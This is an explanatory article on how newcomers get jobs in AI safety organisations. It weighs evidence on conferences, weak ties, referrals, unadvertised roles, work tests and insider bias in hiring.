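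The cancellation reduced an academic's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%, so roughly one academic in 40 who would have written such a paper did not. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624. The losses were clearest between people at different institutions and between people presenting on the same broad theme. Campos and colleagues found no clear fall in the total number of papers each person published. Academics who missed the meeting may have found other co-authors, though the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this.

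So a conference may change whom people work with more than how much they produce. That can still be valuable, because papers by pairs who met at conferences that took place appeared in journals ranked about five places higher. The result supports going to conferences, but it can't show whether scheduled meetings, talks or chance conversations produced the collaborations. The political scientists also had one to four years to publish together, while someone trying to enter AI safety may need a result within months.

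Cheaper travel has a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a study of chemists, which found that collaborations increased by 50% after a low-cost airline began flying a route. Strong scientists whose local colleagues were weaker benefited most. That should encourage AI safety researchers who live far from Berkeley or London, but a cheap route lets people visit each other repeatedly, which a single conference doesn't.

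### From acquaintance to job

The cancelled political science meeting would also have hosted a job market, where universities hold first interviews. Yet the share of candidates who found academic posts that year exactly matched the share in the years before and after. Universities may simply have had a certain number of posts to fill and filled them by other means. The overall share can't show whether different candidates got the jobs, or whether the jobs suited them less well. But the result illustrates how counting jobs found through conferences could overstate their effect on the field. When an employer has one opening, a 1:1 may help one candidate get it instead of another without adding a job.

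For job seekers, the most relevant evidence is about weak ties, meaning acquaintances rather than close friends. According to an old theory in sociology, acquaintances are especially useful in a job search because they move in different circles and hear of different openings. Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and colleagues tested this in experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users. *Science* published the results in 2022, and MIT News described the experiments at the time.

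LinkedIn had randomly given its users different versions of the algorithm that suggests new connections, and some versions led people to add more weak ties than others. The researchers used only the differences caused by this random assignment, so they could separate the effect of the ties from the tendency of ambitious or sociable people to collect more contacts. They counted a job as coming through a tie when someone joined a company where their contact had been working at least a year earlier, provided the two had been connected for at least a year.

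Weaker ties led to more job moves, but when tie strength was measured by mutual connections, this held only up to a point. Moderately weak ties worked best, and contacts with hardly any mutual connections were less useful. When tie strength was measured by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties worked best. Weak ties helped more in digital industries, while strong ties helped more in less digital ones. Earlier studies without random assignment had suggested that strong ties were more useful. Sinan Aral, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the experiments provide evidence in the opposite direction.

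A 1:1 with a stranger usually creates a weak tie, and AI safety is a highly digital field, so the LinkedIn experiments give some support to the idea that such meetings lead to jobs. The results may also be a reason to ask for introductions and to prefer people with a few shared contacts over complete strangers. But the researchers couldn't see whether a contact had recommended anyone, passed on a vacancy or done nothing. They also studied a very large labour market, where an acquaintance may know of hundreds of openings that a job seeker wouldn't otherwise find. AI safety is much smaller, and many of its vacancies appear on a few public job boards, so a new acquaintance there probably knows of fewer openings that the job seeker hasn't seen. The contact may be more useful for a recommendation or for advice on which jobs to apply for, but the experiments didn't measure either.

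## How AI safety organisations hire, and who is left out

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations need. The interviews mainly covered technical research, and MATS published general impressions rather than counts. Many talented junior researchers want to enter the field, but few senior people can supervise them, and each can take on only a few before the supervision suffers. An organisation may therefore have the money to hire another researcher but nobody to supervise them.

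This makes a bad hire a serious problem. Suppose a senior researcher can supervise four people. A recruit who needs constant help takes up at least a quarter of that capacity, and the organisation may take months to notice. Employers therefore look for people who can work with little supervision. Interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a calibrated reference, meaning one from someone whose standards they know. They trusted these more than credentials, job interviews or even publications, and gave little weight to ordinary academic recommendations because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

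MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its fellowship gives mentors three months to observe each fellow. But the explanation is plausible, and interviewees also criticised fellowships, saying that three months is often too short to tell a researcher who can work independently from one who does well under close supervision.

Some jobs are unavailable for other reasons. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal limits on staff numbers. The leading AI companies mostly use their own engineers to build safety methods into their products, because the work requires knowledge of their internal systems.

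### What half an hour can show

In a one-on-one meeting, a job seeker can learn what an employer needs, get an introduction and make a first impression. An 80,000 Hours adviser writes that even a good chat at an event can help an applicant, because it suggests that they are thoughtful and understand the field. Someone with hundreds of applications to read may then give theirs a second look.

However, a half-hour meeting reveals little about whether someone chooses good research questions, works quickly or copes without guidance. Employers learn these things by working with someone for weeks, which supports Kane's advice to fellows to put their project first. A useful reference must also come from someone who has worked with the candidate, although a person who has met them only once can still refer them.

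A 1:1 can still lead to joint work. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), Gergő Gáspár, who blogs about building the AI safety field, gives the example of someone who meets an organisation at a conference, gets a small contract, does the work well and then gets a job. Job seekers may do better to look for a small task like this than for another introduction.

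In July 2025, a group of recruiters answered job seekers' questions online (Richards, Kathuria and colleagues, *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, 2025). One of them, Dee Kathuria, had moved from marketing to recruiting for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Kathuria found one-on-one meetings far more helpful than expected, but still needed five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours of research, interviews and tests to get a job.

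### Public work and cold applications

80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, published in September 2025, reports what 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said about hiring. They strongly advised applicants to publish work such as posts, videos or useful tools. Much like the evidence in a good meeting request, public work shows employers that someone is capable, energetic and reasonable, but it also reaches people the applicant never thought of contacting.

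The leaders also recommended attending events, especially in Washington. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI safety. Several thought that, except for technical research jobs, a talented person with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about the field from a course or fellowship. This is more encouraging than the MATS interviews, probably because those focused on technical research. 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many leaders gave each piece of advice, so we can't tell from the survey whether the leaders value public work more than personal contacts.

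The 80,000 Hours adviser also says that AI safety organisations hire lots of people from cold applications. Many of them pay applicants to do work tests and grade the tests without seeing names, which helps them find good candidates they had never heard of. The adviser gives no numbers, but has spoken with hundreds of people trying to enter the field.

Luca, one of 80,000 Hours' own recruits, benefited from both public work and a contact. He had built the AI Safety Talent Network, a website that matches people with opportunities. He came to 80,000 Hours' attention when someone in its network recommended talking to him, and he still had to pass a multi-stage assessment before getting an offer.

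80,000 Hours' general career guide puts more emphasis on contacts. *How to actually get a job* recommends making referrals the core of a job search, and estimates that answering a job-board advertisement has about a 1% chance of success. At that rate, 100 independent applications would give a 63% chance of at least one offer. The guide also recommends proving ability by doing some of the work. When 80,000 Hours was hiring a web engineer, an applicant who was still in high school sent in a redesigned version of its career quiz and immediately became one of the top candidates.

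### How many jobs go unadvertised?

Gáspár wouldn't be surprised if organisations filled 30% to 50% of paid roles without an open hiring round. His range includes closed rounds, volunteers who become employees, and people who raise money for their own projects. A commenter on his post agreed, but estimated that over 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires happen without public advertising.

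The two guesses are compatible if senior people make up between a sixth and a half of all hires. But the commenter was responding to Gáspár's figure, so the agreement adds little evidence. Gáspár also warns that applying only to open rounds roughly halves someone's chances, which would be true only if they had as good a chance at the unadvertised jobs. If the commenter is right, employers advertise about four out of five junior jobs, so a newcomer who relies on job boards misses much less than a senior professional does.

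80,000 Hours also gives a figure of 30% to 50% for the share of jobs in general that people find through connections. Its source is Schmutte (2016), *How do social networks affect labor markets?*, a review of research on the general labour market, which reports that 30% to 50% of workers say they found their current job through a referral. This figure is based on surveys, but it isn't specific to AI safety. It also doesn't show how many jobs go unadvertised, since a friend can recommend someone for an advertised job.

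| Estimate | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gáspár: 30–50% | Paid roles in the movement filled outside open rounds | Guess |
| Commenter: over 80% senior, about 20% junior | Hires without a public advertisement | Guess from experience |
| Schmutte: 30–50% | Workers in general who say a referral led to their current job | Surveys |

Lester, Rivers and Topa (2021), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Referrals on Labor Market Outcomes*, give another survey-based estimate, which is slightly higher, that a referral plays some part in hiring for about half of all jobs. This includes cases where the worker learned of the job elsewhere and a contact helped later.

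Employers differ in how much they rely on open applications. In the discussion with recruiters, Calum Richards said that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, fills a large majority of its roles through applications. It rarely advertises a job if it expects to find someone through a closed round. Evan Vandermeer of Open Philanthropy said that many organisations run closed rounds for people they already know about. He suggested becoming known by volunteering, attending EA Global and sending thoughtful applications, even if they are unsuccessful.

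### People who don't know the language

Hiring through contacts favours people who already belong to the community. Gáspár argues that many skilled applicants fail because they lack "context", his term for familiarity with the field's ideas, organisations, leading figures and culture. His remedies include going to conferences and, for those admitted to EA Global, arriving a week early to work from a local office. This is much harder for someone in Nairobi than for someone in London, and much harder for people who have jobs or care for children.

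In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety interviewed others about hiring there. They began with jobs for generalists, who run operations, build organisations and manage research. In seven interviews and one written reply, four people said personal connections were the most common route into these jobs, and all but one of the others implied it. The small sample came mostly from organisations working on governance or building the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published evidence, also concludes that personal connections are probably a generalist's most promising way in. Fellowships mostly select for research skills, so generalists have fewer chances to prove themselves through joint work.

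The same two interviewers then spoke to experienced people changing career. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated move of their careers. Most of the interviewees had come forward after reading about the first study, so people with frustrating experiences were probably overrepresented. But five people involved in hiring gave similar accounts, describing questions about values that rewarded candidates for attending the right events, taking part in the right programmes and using the right vocabulary.

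Even insiders can fail this kind of screening. Richards had been involved in effective altruism for nearly a decade when an organisation rejected his application for showing too little agreement with its ideas. He hadn't realised that he needed to mention his involvement.

Employers have good reason to want staff who share their purpose. In a small organisation, someone who doesn't take catastrophic risks from AI seriously may spend months arguing against the basic strategy or pursue the wrong projects. But it is hard to tell people who don't care about the mission from people who care but haven't learned the field's vocabulary.

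One hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group replied to Gáspár that they try to make this distinction. The manager thought such groups had hired too many insiders, so they set out to recruit more widely. They don't expect applicants to know phrases such as "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it), but they do want people who understand the ideas, focus on having an impact and take both AI risk and fairly short timelines seriously. This opens the job to outsiders, though less so to people who think advanced AI is decades away. The manager warned that they might be in a minority.

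### Older and more experienced applicants

Although the field is short of senior people, Gáspár expects that employers filling senior roles that require a lot of context will often choose a less experienced insider over an older newcomer. These employers worry about having to argue over which risks matter most, and they assume that older people change their minds less easily. Gáspár thinks the assumption about age is probably true on average, but that is a poor reason to reject a particular applicant when the employer could just ask them.

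*Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* complains that organisations often seem to want only "experienced senior EA's", meaning people with both long careers and long involvement in effective altruism. There can't be many such people in so young a community. Zurek, describing the employer's side, says that candidates for senior operations jobs are mostly either juniors who share the mission or seniors who don't.

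Several people in the generalist study thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most of these jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to build. One described a hire with no background in the field who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A commenter who had run an AI safety group doubted that this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring, which the field lacks. Both views could be right for different jobs, since running payroll requires far less knowledge of the field than choosing which research to fund.

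Some employers hire outsiders. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the page for a panel discussion, introduces Joping Chai, who came to Apollo Research from outside the community after working in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's public service. Chai is now Apollo's people and operations manager. But the same page says that people get these jobs mostly through referrals and familiarity with the field.

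Some experienced applicants also face prejudice about their previous work. Several people told a public health professional with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although public health often involves making quick decisions with little information. Experiences of age discrimination differ. One commenter on Gáspár's post had often met people who assumed that older people are closed-minded. Another, who had just turned 50 and worked for an organisation that helps people enter the field, had found colleagues receptive.

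### A narrower range of people and views

People tend to socialise with others like themselves. In the University of Georgia's *It matters who you know*, Schmutte explains that this can make referrals useful, because good workers often know other good workers, but it can also keep opportunities within one social or ethnic group. He says such networks can have an "old boys club" character.

Lester and colleagues found in an American survey that people referred by business contacts started on wages about 16% higher than people without a referral, while those referred by family or friends started on wages about 9% lower. Their model suggests that business referrals increase inequality because they mainly help workers who already have good prospects, while referrals from family and friends reduce it by helping people who struggle to find work in other ways. Contacts made at a professional conference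 are more like business contacts. If the same pattern holds in AI safety, many of the people who get jobs through conference contacts would have found good jobs anyway.

Hiring insiders may also leave an organisation with few people who disagree with its assumptions. Participants in the generalist study said the field lacked people who understood how businesses and governments work and could speak credibly to outsiders. This could be a serious weakness for organisations that want to influence governments.

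### What open rounds cost

Employers often avoid open hiring rounds because they take so much time. One organisation in the career-change interviews received 670 applications for a single job, and just reading them at five minutes each would take 56 hours. AI has made this worse by producing applications so closely tailored to the job that reviewers can't trust them. Gáspár adds that the field is small enough for managers to believe they already know most of the eligible people, though he seems to doubt it.

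Open rounds also take a lot of applicants' time. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, for a job managing a small team. If 500 people each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and only one gets the job. A closed round saves most of them this effort but also removes their chance of being hired.

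In an online debate about hiring through networks, one commenter argued that it makes bad hires more likely, and that a bad hire can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. Another replied that the savings from four to six cheap hires would cover one disastrous hire. If a bad hire costs as much as five rounds and hiring through contacts saves the whole cost of a round, it saves money overall unless it leads to more than one extra bad hire in every five. This calculation leaves out the better candidate an open round might have found. The risk of a bad hire also depends on what the contact knows, since a former supervisor's assessment may well prevent bad hires, while a friend's enthusiasm may cause them.

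### Ways to rely less on contacts

Work tests let unknown applicants show what they can do. In the generalist study, work tests were the most common basis for choosing operations staff, even among employers who otherwise disagreed. One organisation in the career-change interviews found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

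Long tests discourage people with jobs and families. A professional with 15 years' experience told the recruiters that a seven-hour paid test had put them off applying for a job they were excited about. The professional also cited research in which work samples predicted job performance only slightly better than structured interviews (correlations of 0.54 and 0.51). Vandermeer defended long tests for complicated roles but agreed that employers should keep asking whether a shorter one would do. A colleague said Open Philanthropy was trying to use one test instead of two where it could.

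Interviewees told MATS Research that fellowships could give every fellow a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgment, speed, communication and independence. Fellows could then show a useful reference to employers the mentor doesn't know personally. Employers would still need to know how strict each mentor is, and mentors might hesitate to write anything damaging. These evaluations wouldn't help people who can't get into a fellowship. Zurek reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and suggests that they invite one another's strongest rejected candidates straight to a later stage of selection.

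Some of the MATS interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many people as current fellowships but would produce less research. Although others find three months too short, four weeks may be enough to see whether someone fits a particular team, even if it can't show whether they could lead their own research. Such trials would suit recent graduates better than experienced professionals, who may have to leave a job to take part.

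80,000 Hours also searches for candidates on employers' behalf. An employer describes the person it needs, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a human headhunter refines the list. In August 2026, De Santis reported that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. Someone with no contacts at an organisation can therefore still come to its attention, though 80,000 Hours wants its headhunters to have professional networks. About half of the people employers hired for these roles had never been in the database. They may have come through open rounds or the employers' own contacts, but De Santis doesn't say how many came through each.
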